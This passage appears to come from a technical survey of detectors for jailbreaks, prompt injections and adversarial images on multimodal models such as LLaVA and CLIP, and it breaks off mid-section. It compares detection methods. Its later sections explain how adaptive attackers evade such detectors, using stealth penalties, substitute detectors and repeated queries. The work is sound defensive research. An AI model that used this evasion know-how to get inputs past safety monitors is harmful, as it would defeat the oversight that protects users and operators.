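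A second detector, KCD, makes no assumption about the shape of the datasets. It subtracts the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 50th-nearest benign one. On LLaVA its AUROC was 0.977, slightly below MCD's, but its average FPR was better, at 10% compared with 15%. The FPR varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over 20 runs and a best result of 1.7%. The contrastive-scoring paper suggests that the cause is the compression network, which has about a million parameters and only 2,000 training examples. An operator who trains the network once could easily get a poor version, so training several and comparing them on held-out data is worthwhile.

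The two detectors' extra calculations took only 4% to 5.5% as long as one run of LLaVA, whereas FlowGuard needs two additional runs.

The method learns from examples labelled by harmful intent, so it too relies on a signal of harm. The reward for grouping examples by dataset also encourages the network to learn features that identify each dataset. The held-out test described earlier reduces this concern because most of its data comes from other sources, but its only harmless inputs in the format of the attacks are ordinary text prompts.

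### Do the states have to come from the target model?

If hidden states contain information about how the target model handles an input, they should detect adversarial inputs better than a general description of the same input does. The contrastive-scoring experiments tested this with FLAVA, a separate model that turns images and text into embeddings. The first comparison used the same scoring rule for the target model and FLAVA, fitted only to benign MM-Vet2 questions. The table gives overall AUROC.

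| Scoring rule | LLaVA hidden states | FLAVA embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.964 | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.994 | 0.977 |

LLaVA's own hidden states did better than FLAVA's with both rules. With Mahalanobis distance, using FLAVA's states instead nearly quadrupled the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 0.6% to 2.3%. FLAVA's score of 0.977 was still well above HiddenDetect's 0.805 and GradSafe's 0.851 in the same test, even though both of those methods use LLaVA's internals. Most of the difference between attacks and benign questions could therefore be detected without access to the target model, although this was the easy single-dataset test described earlier.

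The second comparison, on the harder benchmark, shows a much larger gap. MCD scored 0.986 on LLaVA's states, while the best classifiers on FLAVA embeddings scored about 0.6. The paper concludes that the target model's internals are essential. But MCD used a trained compression network and a contrastive score, while the FLAVA classifiers were the simple clustering and logistic baselines described earlier. Because the method and the source of the vectors both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

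Another result in the same experiments suggests that "essential" is too strong. JailDAM uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model. When the researchers gave it malicious examples to compare with, its AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915, slightly above HiddenDetect's 0.901 on LLaVA. The malicious training examples made up for JailDAM's lack of access to the target model, at least in comparison with HiddenDetect, which had no such examples.

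The FLAVA control doesn't isolate the effect of fusion either, because FLAVA also combines images and text. LLaVA's states may do better because of its safety training or because its language model is much larger. A control for fusion would run LLaVA on the image and the text separately, join the two vectors and fit the same kind of detector to the result. If this detector did as well as the one fitted to the joint state, detection wouldn't need anything fusion adds.

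### SALLIE: neighbours at several layers

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a simpler score and a broader set of attacks. Besides jailbreaks, its tests include prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to override the application's own. An injection may request something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email, so it may leave no harm signal.

SALLIE takes the last input token's hidden state at each layer in a chosen range $\mathcal{L}$. At every layer it finds the $k$ most similar training examples and calculates the share that are malicious. The score is the average share:

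$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}$$

The training set pools text and image inputs, with about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs. They applied the same limit to HiddenDetect and KCD, so the results show how these detectors perform when false alarms must be rare. KCD's figures are averages over three training runs.

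| Detector | FPR, text | FPR, images | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 2% | 0% | 17% | 70% | 100% | 91% |
| KCD, Gemma-3 | 4% | 34% | 31% | 31% | 0% | 15% |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 32% | 9% | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 6% | 0% | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 11% | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

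HiddenDetect missed 17% of text jailbreaks but 70% of text injections, as one would expect from a detector of refusal. It also missed every image jailbreak. These came from FigStep, on which Jiang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.846 with LLaVA. The strict threshold may account for much of the difference. The developers of a competing detector ran this test, so an independent replication would be useful.

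Neither nearest-neighbour method stayed within the 0.1% limit on the test data. On Phi-3.5, KCD flagged 32% of benign text and SALLIE flagged 11% of benign images. SALLIE's setting for those images uses 11 neighbours at each of eight layers, 88 in total, and a threshold of 0.06, so about six malicious neighbours are enough to flag an image. This was rare for benign images in the validation data but much more common in the test data.

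SALLIE did better on Phi-3.5 images with a less tailored setting. When Azov and colleagues kept a layer range and neighbour count chosen jointly for Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, and adjusted only the threshold, F1 on those images rose from 0.96 to 0.99 with no false alarms. The whole test set has only about 1,000 benign inputs, including text, which is too few to confirm an FPR as low as 0.1%. The shared setting also transferred to Gemma-4, which they hadn't used to choose it. Adjusting the threshold for that model raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98. The shared setting didn't help on Gemma-3 images, and SALLIE did poorly on SmolVLM2, the smallest of the models, under every setting.

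An average detection rate can hide a complete failure on one source of attacks. With Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of image injections from one benchmark, VPI-Bench, and none of the 140 from another, Astra. With Phi-3.5, it caught every injection from both. Averaging Gemma-3's hidden states over all positions, instead of using only the last, caught 76% of the Astra injections, so the information was present in the model. But the same change made the detector unusable on text, where it flagged more than 80% of benign inputs.

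Azov and colleagues made the Astra images by rendering malicious prompts as text in eight colour schemes. The benign images came from visual question sets. A detector could therefore do well on Astra by recognising rendered text. Testing it on harmless prompts rendered in the same colours would show whether it relies on this.

GPT-4.1 mini, which read each input and judged whether it was malicious, had the highest overall F1 in the comparison, 0.93. Fully calibrated SALLIE reached 0.87 on Phi-3.5. However, GPT-4.1 mini missed 33% of image jailbreaks and 23% of image injections, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed none. Access to hidden states therefore appears to help most when the attack is in the image. SALLIE also runs without sending users' inputs to another company. It took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds on a 1,000-token text, depending on the model.

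## Using image–text similarity in models of the CLIP type

CLIP-type models generate no written answer and have no joint attention, so a detector has to work from their image–text similarities. Cross-modal inspection here means examining an image's similarity scores with many captions instead of only the highest score.

An attacker who wants CLIP to label a photograph of a mug "teapot" has to change the photograph's similarities to the class captions. The attacker doesn't have to control its similarities to other captions, such as "an animal", so these may end up in a combination that genuine photographs rarely produce.

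### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector on this idea. It compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. If $z_I(x)$ is the image's embedding and each row of $Z_T$ is the embedding of one prompt, all scaled to length 1, the responses are 70 cosine similarities:

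$$s(x)=Z_T\,z_I(x)$$

The detector condenses these into 43 numbers. For each category, it records the total, mean, spread and maximum of the positive responses. It also calculates each category's share of the overall positive total, the entropy of these shares and the gap between the two largest. The shares differ only slightly. For one CIFAR-10 image, their entropy was 1.923 nats, compared with 1.946 for seven equal shares.

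Related prompts should get similar responses. To check this, Vashagh and Razavi-Far link each prompt to its nearest neighbours among the text embeddings. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, the graph energy is:

$$E_G(x)=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

A high value means the responses for linked prompts differ. Other features show whether the differences come from a few prompts or many, and how much the responses change when the detector repeatedly blends each one with the average of its neighbours.

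The detector also measures how far each category's responses lie from those of clean training images, using the square of the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier. It keeps this distance for the two categories with the largest shares. Finally, it makes three slightly altered copies of the image, using changes such as a small shift, mild blur or a change of contrast. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of alterations, the two stability features are:

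$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{T}}z_I(x)\cdot z_I(a(x))\qquad\qquad \Delta(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{T}}\lVert s(x)-s(a(x))\rVert$$

The last of the 43 numbers is the length of the image embedding. By the paper's definition, this length is always 1, so either it contributes nothing or the code uses the length before scaling.

A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the 43 numbers into a suspicion score. Unlike FlowGuard, which is a one-class detector, it trains on both clean and attacked images.

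### An example with four prompts

Suppose CLIP has to choose between "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a teapot". A genuine photograph of a teapot and an altered photograph of a red mug both have a similarity of 0.30 to the teapot caption and 0.25 to the mug caption. The prompt bank has four prompts, two in each category, and the two in each category are linked to each other. All the similarities are invented.

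| | Genuine teapot | Altered mug |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "teapot" | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "a container" (object) | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| "a piece of tableware" (object) | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| "an animal" (animal) | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| "a pet" (animal) | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gap between the categories' shares | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Graph energy | 0.0002 | 0.0164 |

For the altered mug, the graph energy is $(0.28-0.18)^2+(0.21-0.13)^2=0.0164$, 82 times the value for the genuine teapot. The disagreement between related prompts therefore separates the two photographs, which confidence can't do. A genuine teapot in the shape of a cat might also produce odd responses, so the detector still depends on how varied its clean training images are.

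The method uses fixed prompts to define 70 directions along which it measures the image embedding, and it doesn't use the user's text. It therefore detects altered images but can't detect a compositional attack that combines an ordinary book cover with an ordinary question.

### Results on seen and unseen attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three labelled image datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) and three CLIP-type models with different image encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt). They used five attacks on CLIP's class scores. PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack change pixel values within a fixed limit of about 8/255 or 10/255, CW penalises large changes instead of capping them, and Flow bends the image slightly.

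In the table, "seen" means that the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, and "unseen" means that it was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks. The last column gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability, the confidence score described earlier, computed over the class captions. Each range covers all the attacks and models.

| Dataset | Response profile, seen | Response profile, unseen | Maximum softmax probability |
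|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.66–0.96 |
| STL-10 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.58–0.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.91–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 |

MI-FGSM is PGD with momentum, and AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simpler iterative attack. CW and Flow are therefore better tests of whether the detector generalises, and its AUROC on them was still 0.90 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the detector transfers between pixel attacks, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report detection rates at a low FPR for unseen attacks.

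### Confidence on CLIP is unpredictable

The response profile beat maximum softmax probability in 39 of the 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack when it was trained on the same attack. This comparison favours the profile, because maximum softmax probability needs no training on attacks. Against unseen attacks, maximum softmax probability did better in 10 of 36 combinations, including 8 of the 12 on Tiny-ImageNet.

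Confidence worked best on Tiny-ImageNet, where it separated CW images from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 on the other two datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set CW's confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 10. With Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, an image that reaches this margin has a confidence of at least 99.1%. The attacked images probably stood out because clean images in a 200-class problem often get lower confidence. On the easier datasets, clean images also get very high confidence, so the attacked ones are harder to distinguish. An attacker could presumably remove the advantage on Tiny-ImageNet by choosing a smaller $\kappa$.

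Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested a similar confidence score, MCM, and also got erratic results. Against attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 on STL-10 but 0.41 to 0.44 on CIFAR-100, which is below chance. STL-10 was the best dataset for confidence here but the worst in the other study. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this reversal. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' attacks target the embedding instead of the class scores, and an image displaced in this way needn't match any caption well. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's objective can't predict whether attacked images will have unusually high confidence, unusually low confidence or neither.

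### What each group of features adds

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed groups of features in one setting, PGD on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16:

| Features | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 0.947 | 74% |
| Category statistics and clean-reference distances | 0.953 | 76% |
| Category statistics and graph | 0.967 | 84% |
| Category statistics and stability | 0.978 | 88% |
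| Category statistics, graph and stability | 0.986 | 92% |
| All | 0.987 | 93% |

The two stability features helped more than the eight graph features. One of the stability features, $S(x)$, compares image embeddings with each other and doesn't use the prompts. The ablation doesn't include a detector with only the stability features, which would show how much the prompt bank contributes. Even the full detector would be hard to use as a gate, because if one image in a thousand were attacked, fewer than 2% of its alarms at a 5% false positive rate would be real.

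*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that, under weak noise, images attacked with PGD moved less in CLIP's embedding space than clean images did, and became more sensitive only when the noise was stronger. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found the same reversal with Gaussian noise and with changes to colour and geometry. A fixed rule that flags unstable images, as feature squeezing does, could therefore miss these attacks if its alterations are too weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's classifier learns from examples whether attacked images are more or less stable than clean ones, but what it learns may hold only for alterations of the same strength.

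The altered copies also slow the detector. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, it took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with the copies and 13 without them. Maximum softmax probability took 6 milliseconds, so calculating the detector's other features took longer than running the image encoder once.

It is less clear how much the choice of prompts matters. According to the paper's abstract, the detector remains effective when the prompts vary, but the paper gives no figures for this. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that wording can matter a great deal. Their detector, A⁴D, checks images meant for other classifiers by using CLIP to compare them with ten prompts, such as "An image with noise". The nearly identical prompt "A noisy image" was useless against every attack they tried.

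A⁴D combines the ten similarities into one score, using only 200 clean images to set their weights. Its AUROC was 0.94 or higher in 15 of 16 tests with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and BIM, which produce noise-like changes, but only 0.63 to 0.86 for CW and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes made by CW and DeepFool follow the image's edges more closely, so they look less like noise. The researchers did not train the detector on attacks, but they chose its prompts by their performance on a validation set.

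### Topological signatures and batch tests

A detector can also look at how a whole batch of images sits in the embedding space. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, compared the shape of a cloud of image embeddings with the shape of the cloud formed by the class captions. Their tool, persistent homology, links every pair of points closer than a distance $\epsilon$ and tracks what happens as $\epsilon$ grows. Separate groups merge, and loops and cavities appear and then close. If a feature of dimension $i$ appears at distance $b$ and disappears at $d$, the total persistence of a cloud $X$ is:

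$$\text{Pers}_i(X)=\sum_{(b,d)}(d-b)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much long-lived features count. The mismatch between image cloud $X$ and text cloud $Y$ is the difference in total persistence, summed over dimensions:

$$L_{TP}(X,Y)=\sum_i\left|\text{Pers}_i(X)-\text{Pers}_i(Y)\right|$$

For separate groups of points and $\alpha=1$, total persistence is the length of the shortest network that joins all the points. Three image points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 give a length of 3. If the text cloud's length is 2, the mismatch is 1. An attack that moves the last image point from 3 to 5 increases the image length to 5 and the mismatch to 3.

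When Vu and colleagues gradually replaced clean images with attacked ones, this mismatch rose steadily in nearly every experiment. They suggest that attacks push an image towards a new label without placing it neatly among that label's genuine images, so the cloud of images becomes more scattered. A second measure of mismatch rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on ImageNet with the same family of models.

To detect attacks, they use a two-sample test, which asks whether two groups of images could come from the same distribution. The test relies on a similarity function $k$ between images and calculates:

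$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are images from a clean reference group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are images from the batch under test. The result is near zero if the groups are alike. Vu and colleagues added a topological part to $k$, based on how much each image contributes to the mismatch with the captions. They used batches of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, added another 1,000 or 3,000 clean images to fill out the point cloud, and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

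On CIFAR-10, the existing test SAMMD was already nearly perfect against many attacks, so topology could add little. The gains were clearer on ImageNet. Against PGD with a budget of 1/255, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 16.7 percentage points on four models. At 4/255, it rose by 14.3 and 8.2 points on two CLIP models but did not rise on two BLIP models, where SAMMD had already detected every attacked batch.

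A batch alarm means the group looks unusual, but it doesn't identify the altered image. The test also can't run on a single upload, because $\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')$ needs at least two images. If one image in a thousand is an attack, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no attack, and most of the rest contain exactly one. Vu and colleagues' tests used batches made up entirely of attacked images, so their results don't show whether one altered image among 99 clean ones would trigger an alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate is per batch, so a million images at this attack rate would produce about 450 false alarms, each covering 100 images.

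A batch of photographs taken at night could also trigger an alarm, because the test looks for any difference from the reference group. The test is better suited to monitoring than to blocking, for example to check whether one account has uploaded hundreds of altered images.

In principle, each image's topological contribution could be used to score it individually. Vu and colleagues plotted this contribution for 500 CIFAR-10 images, and attacked images had a visibly different distribution. But calculating it exactly requires rebuilding the whole point cloud for every image, which they consider too much computation.

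### Distance from clean embeddings

Embedding-geometry detectors also need a clean reference group, but they score one image at a time. GAD-VLP, a 2025 method from the group that later developed GeoDetect, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe it, applies four measures to a model's embeddings. GeoDetect uses the same four:

- The k-nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the closest clean embeddings.
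- Mahalanobis distance, which MCD also uses, is measured here from the average of the clean embeddings.
- Kernel density estimation measures how crowded the space around the image is with clean embeddings.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. GeoDetect calculates it at several layers and gives the results to a logistic classifier.

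Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks push embeddings away from the region that clean images occupy, and prove that attacked embeddings are then further from clean ones on average. However, the proof assumes that attacked embeddings lie more than three times as far from this region as clean ones do, so it already assumes most of what a detector relies on.

The measures worked very well on CLIP. They were also tested on ALBEF and TCL, which add a fusion encoder on top of the separate image and text encoders. The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet for image attacks with a budget of 8/255.

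| Measure | CLIP, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| LID | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

All four measures did much worse when the attack targeted the fused embedding. Three of them use only the image encoder's output, which such an attack may leave close to normal. LID, which also uses the fusion encoder, held up better than nearest neighbours but no better than Mahalanobis distance. For image–text retrieval with TCL, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell to about 0.33, so the attacked images were usually closer to clean references than clean images were, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

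On CLIP, the nearest-neighbour score takes about a fifth as long as the full response-profile detector and had an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10. The response profile did better in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's direct comparison, which used attacks designed with each detector in mind. Against attackers who don't know about the detector, the results so far don't justify the response profile's longer running time.

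### Applying these methods to generative models

A detector can score well on small datasets and still have serious weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all four of GeoDetect's measures had AUROCs above 0.99 even when the attack targeted ALBEF's fused embedding. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the nearest-neighbour measure to near chance. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each shows one labelled object. The response-profile detector has only been tested on images of this general kind, so its high scores may not hold for street scenes, charts or screenshots, where several prompt categories can apply at once.

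Attacks on LLaVA also differ from attacks on CLIP because they can optimise the written answer, after the image has passed through both the encoder and the language model. LLaVA uses the encoder's patch vectors, whereas CLIP compares captions with a single vector that summarises the image. An attack could therefore change the patch vectors enough to alter LLaVA's answer while keeping the summary vector, and therefore the response profile, fairly normal. The ALBEF results make this a realistic concern. Running the detector on images built to attack LLaVA would test it directly.

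Many newer models have an image encoder without a matching text encoder, so there is no text embedding to compare the image embedding with. An operator could run a separate CLIP model alongside, as Krakover and colleagues do for classifiers. That would detect an attack only if changes optimised for the original model also disturb CLIP, and their results for CW and DeepFool suggest that this may not always happen.

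## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most test attacks are fixed, meaning they are built to fool a model and only afterwards run against the detector. An adaptive attack is built by someone who knows which detector it has to evade. A detector may catch every fixed attack because they all share a side effect, such as an unusual embedding or a jump in confidence. If the attack can work without that side effect, an attacker who knows the detector can look for a version that lacks it, and the earlier detection rate is weak evidence that the detector will catch that version.

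### How ten detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know a detector exists. The second knows the detection method and training procedure but doesn't have the trained detector. The third knows everything about the detector, including its parameters.

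Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. None withstood the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Three of the ten detectors used a neural network trained to recognise attacked images. Two of these caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. The fully informed attacker evaded both every time, changing the images only about 10% more than before.

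Another detector ran the classifier 30 times, switching off random parts of it each time, and flagged an image if the predictions varied. Visual semantic entropy, which compares answers to noisy copies of an image, relies on similar reasoning. The 30-run detector still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They found that the attack's objective was hard to optimise and replaced it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes to the images, about five times as large on the photographs of CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

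A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence can look secure merely because it makes gradients, which guide the attacker's optimisation, hard to use. Tramèr and colleagues returned to the subject in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In *MMCert* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues describe it as a common finding that strong adaptive attacks break most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee, with adversarial training as an exception. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, with stronger adaptive attacks bypassing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

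### A test in four stages

A developer can test a detector against increasingly well-informed attackers. The developer should set the threshold using benign data, at a false positive rate the operator can accept, and keep it the same for every attacker.

| Stage | What the attacker knows | Budget to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attack families | Nothing about the detector | Size of the change to each input |
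| Transferred attacks | The method, but not the trained detector | The same, plus the data for building a substitute |
| Attacker with queries | How the live system responds | The same, plus the number of queries and what each returns |
| Attacker with gradients | The model, the detector and the threshold | The same, plus the computing time |

Attacks with different budgets aren't comparable. In FlowGuard's main tests, Yeon and colleagues let the pixel attack VAJM change each value by up to 16/255 but limited APGD to 4/255. Their similar success rates without a defence therefore don't mean the two attacks are equally strong.

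Testing starts with unseen attack families because this stage takes few resources. If a detector fails against attackers who don't know it exists, the other stages are unnecessary.

In a transfer test, the attacker builds a substitute for the detector, attacks that, and submits the results to the real one. Carlini and Wagner tried this on a detector that measured how close an image was to known clean ones. They fitted the detector on 95% of the training images and gave the attacker the remaining 5%. The attack on handwritten digits still succeeded, with changes no larger than before, so keeping the fitted detector secret offered no protection.

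If the attacker can query the system, the test has to specify whether the system returns a score or only a decision, since a score can help the attacker more, as it did with the verifier described earlier. The test also has to count repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding without a flag, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. This figure would be lower if the operator suspends accounts after a few flags, in which case the test should apply the same rule.

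The attacker with gradients should target the detector's actual decision, try several objectives and report the most successful. Two checks can reveal a weak attack. First, an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so a lower success rate than at an earlier stage with the same budget means that the later attack is poor. Second, the success rate should rise with a larger budget. An attack that fails even with no limit on pixel changes is faulty, because an attacker who wants the answer "teapot" could replace the photograph of a mug with a real photograph of a teapot.

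### Counting attempts that succeed without a flag

At every stage, the main result should be the joint rate:

$$J=\frac{\text{attempts that succeed and go unflagged}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

If the system blocks every flagged input, $J$ is the attack success rate with the detector on. Researchers have to count it attempt by attempt, because the separate rates don't determine it. Let $a$ be the success rate before any blocking and $D$ the share of all attempts that the detector flags. Then:

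$$\max(0,\;a-D)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(a,\;1-D)$$

If half the attempts succeed and the detector flags half of all attempts, the joint rate could be anything from 0, if the detector flags exactly the successful attempts, to 50%, if it flags exactly the failures.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, use nearly the same measure, which they call attack success after anomaly detection. They study models that place images, sound and text in one embedding space. They compared an existing attack with one also designed to keep the altered input close to benign embeddings. They then ranked each attacked input's anomaly score against the scores of 100 reference inputs, where a rank near 1% means that almost none of the reference inputs looked more suspicious.

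| Task and detector | Existing attack | Attack that also aims to look benign |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, nearest neighbours | 1.0% | 35.6% |
| Classification, Isolation Forest | 1.0% | 71.3% |
| Retrieval, nearest neighbours | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Retrieval, Isolation Forest | 1.1% | 3.1% |

The Isolation Forest, the kind of detector FlowGuard uses, easily detected the existing attack in both tasks. In classification, it scored the stealthier attack as less suspicious than most of the references. In retrieval, the stealthier attack was only slightly harder to detect, and a threshold that flags the top 5% would probably still catch many of these inputs. These forests took embeddings as input, so the figures don't apply to FlowGuard.

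Zhang and colleagues also prove that the closer an attacked image must stay to benign images, the less closely it can match the target text. This trade-off no longer constrains the attacker if the detector tolerates enough variation to cover the distance between the average image and text embeddings. The proof assumes that the attacker can put the embedding anywhere, which a limit on pixel changes may prevent. Still, it shows why an attack could both succeed and avoid detection despite the trade-off.

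### FlowGuard's test with a stealth penalty

Yeon and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that an attack cannot be both stealthy and successful. FlowGuard's main results belong to the first stage of the protocol, because the detector trains only on benign data. These results include no attacks transferred from a substitute detector and no attacker who queries FlowGuard. The text attack PAIR may send up to 20 queries, but it sends them to the model to refine its request.

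The test assumes an attacker with access to the model's gradients and full knowledge of FlowGuard. The attacker tries to produce a harmful reply while a penalty pulls the attack's FlowVector towards the benign average, and a larger penalty weight puts more emphasis on stealth. In the table, ASR is the attack success rate before FlowGuard blocks anything, and the last column is calculated from the others.

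| Penalty weight | ASR | Average anomaly score | AUROC | Unflagged attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 | 20% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 | 47% |

Yeon and colleagues point out that none of the four weights gives both an ASR above 50% and an average score below FlowGuard's threshold of 0.5. But an average score doesn't show how many individual attempts passed.

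AUROC gives a partial answer. Every flagged attack has a higher score than every unflagged benign input, so:

$$\text{AUROC}\ge D\,(1-\text{FPR})\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad 1-D\ge 1-\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

If the benign inputs were similar to those used to measure FlowGuard's reported false positive rate of 2.4%, at least 20% of the attempts at weight 1 must have gone unflagged. Yeon and colleagues label the outcome at this weight "Detected".

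We still can't calculate the joint rate. Suppose that, of 100 attempts at weight 1, 60 score 0.70 and 40 score 0.475. The average is 0.61, as in the table. If 42 attempts succeed and all are among the 60 flagged, the joint rate is 0. If the 42 include all 40 unflagged attempts, it is 40%. The published averages fit both cases, even though the detector flags every successful attempt in the first and misses 40 of the 42 in the second.

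Suppose instead that FlowGuard flags successful and failed attempts equally often. The minimum unflagged shares then give joint rates of at least 1.4%, 5.2%, 8.4% and 3.2% at the four weights. The highest, at weight 1, is about the same as the 8.3% average for attacks that ignore FlowGuard. The true figure could be lower, because successful attempts may look more unusual than failed ones, or higher, because the calculation uses the smallest possible unflagged share. Either way, an intermediate weight may well be best for the attacker.

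Four weights are too few to find the one that works best for the attacker. Between weights of 1 and 10, the ASR falls from 42.1% to 6.8% and the average score crosses FlowGuard's threshold, but Yeon and colleagues report no results in between. A weight of 10 also seems too high for a sensible attacker to choose. On MM-SafetyBench, asking directly for the harmful content worked 38% of the time without a defence. If the requests in this test were similar, the attack with a weight of 10 did much worse than asking directly.

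### Does the penalty measure stealth?

The penalty uses distance from the benign average as a stand-in for FlowGuard's anomaly score, but a smaller distance doesn't always mean a lower score. An Isolation Forest gives low scores where benign examples are common, which may not be near their average. Suppose one of FlowGuard's four numbers is usually near 1 for one kind of question and near 9 for another, with an average of 5. There may be hardly any benign inputs near 5, so pushing an attack towards that value would make it less successful and might raise its anomaly score.

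The four numbers also have different ranges, so a plain distance depends mostly on the two uniqueness terms, which can grow without limit. Synergy matters most for FlowGuard's detection but might have little influence on the penalty. And the penalty rewards an attack for moving closer to the average even after it has passed the threshold, although the attacker only needs to pass.

Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that the attack optimises a proxy. The attack's poor results might reflect a real strength of FlowGuard, but they could equally come from a badly chosen objective, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised classifier. The forest has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

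Yeon and colleagues also argue that stealth and success should conflict. A jailbreak has to make harmful replies likely when the model would normally suppress them. They say this moves the joint prediction away from the text-only prediction, and FlowGuard measures that movement. The argument is reasonable for attacks that depend on the image but weaker for text jailbreaks, which don't need the image and which got past FlowGuard most often in the fixed tests.

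Large movement does not always distinguish harmless inputs from attacks, even attacks that need both inputs. In the earlier worked example, a harmless question about a green banana could produce the same FlowVector as a compositional attack. The numbers were invented, but the example shows that the definitions allow a harmful input to have a benign FlowVector. Experiments would have to measure how often an attacker can find one.

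This attack succeeded less often as it became stealthier, so FlowGuard probably makes some attacks harder. The test does not show that an attack cannot be both stealthy and successful. To support that claim, Yeon and colleagues would need to optimise against the forest's own score, try many more weights and report how often the attack both succeeded and evaded detection at each weight.

### FlowGuard's test with two inputs aimed at the same reply

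An attacker might try to evade FlowGuard by making the text and the image push the model towards the same reply. Yeon and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 200 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. For each request, they optimised an addition to the text while leaving the image unchanged, and separately optimised the image while leaving the text unchanged. They used the same target for both, a compliant opening to the model's reply. They then combined the altered text and image.

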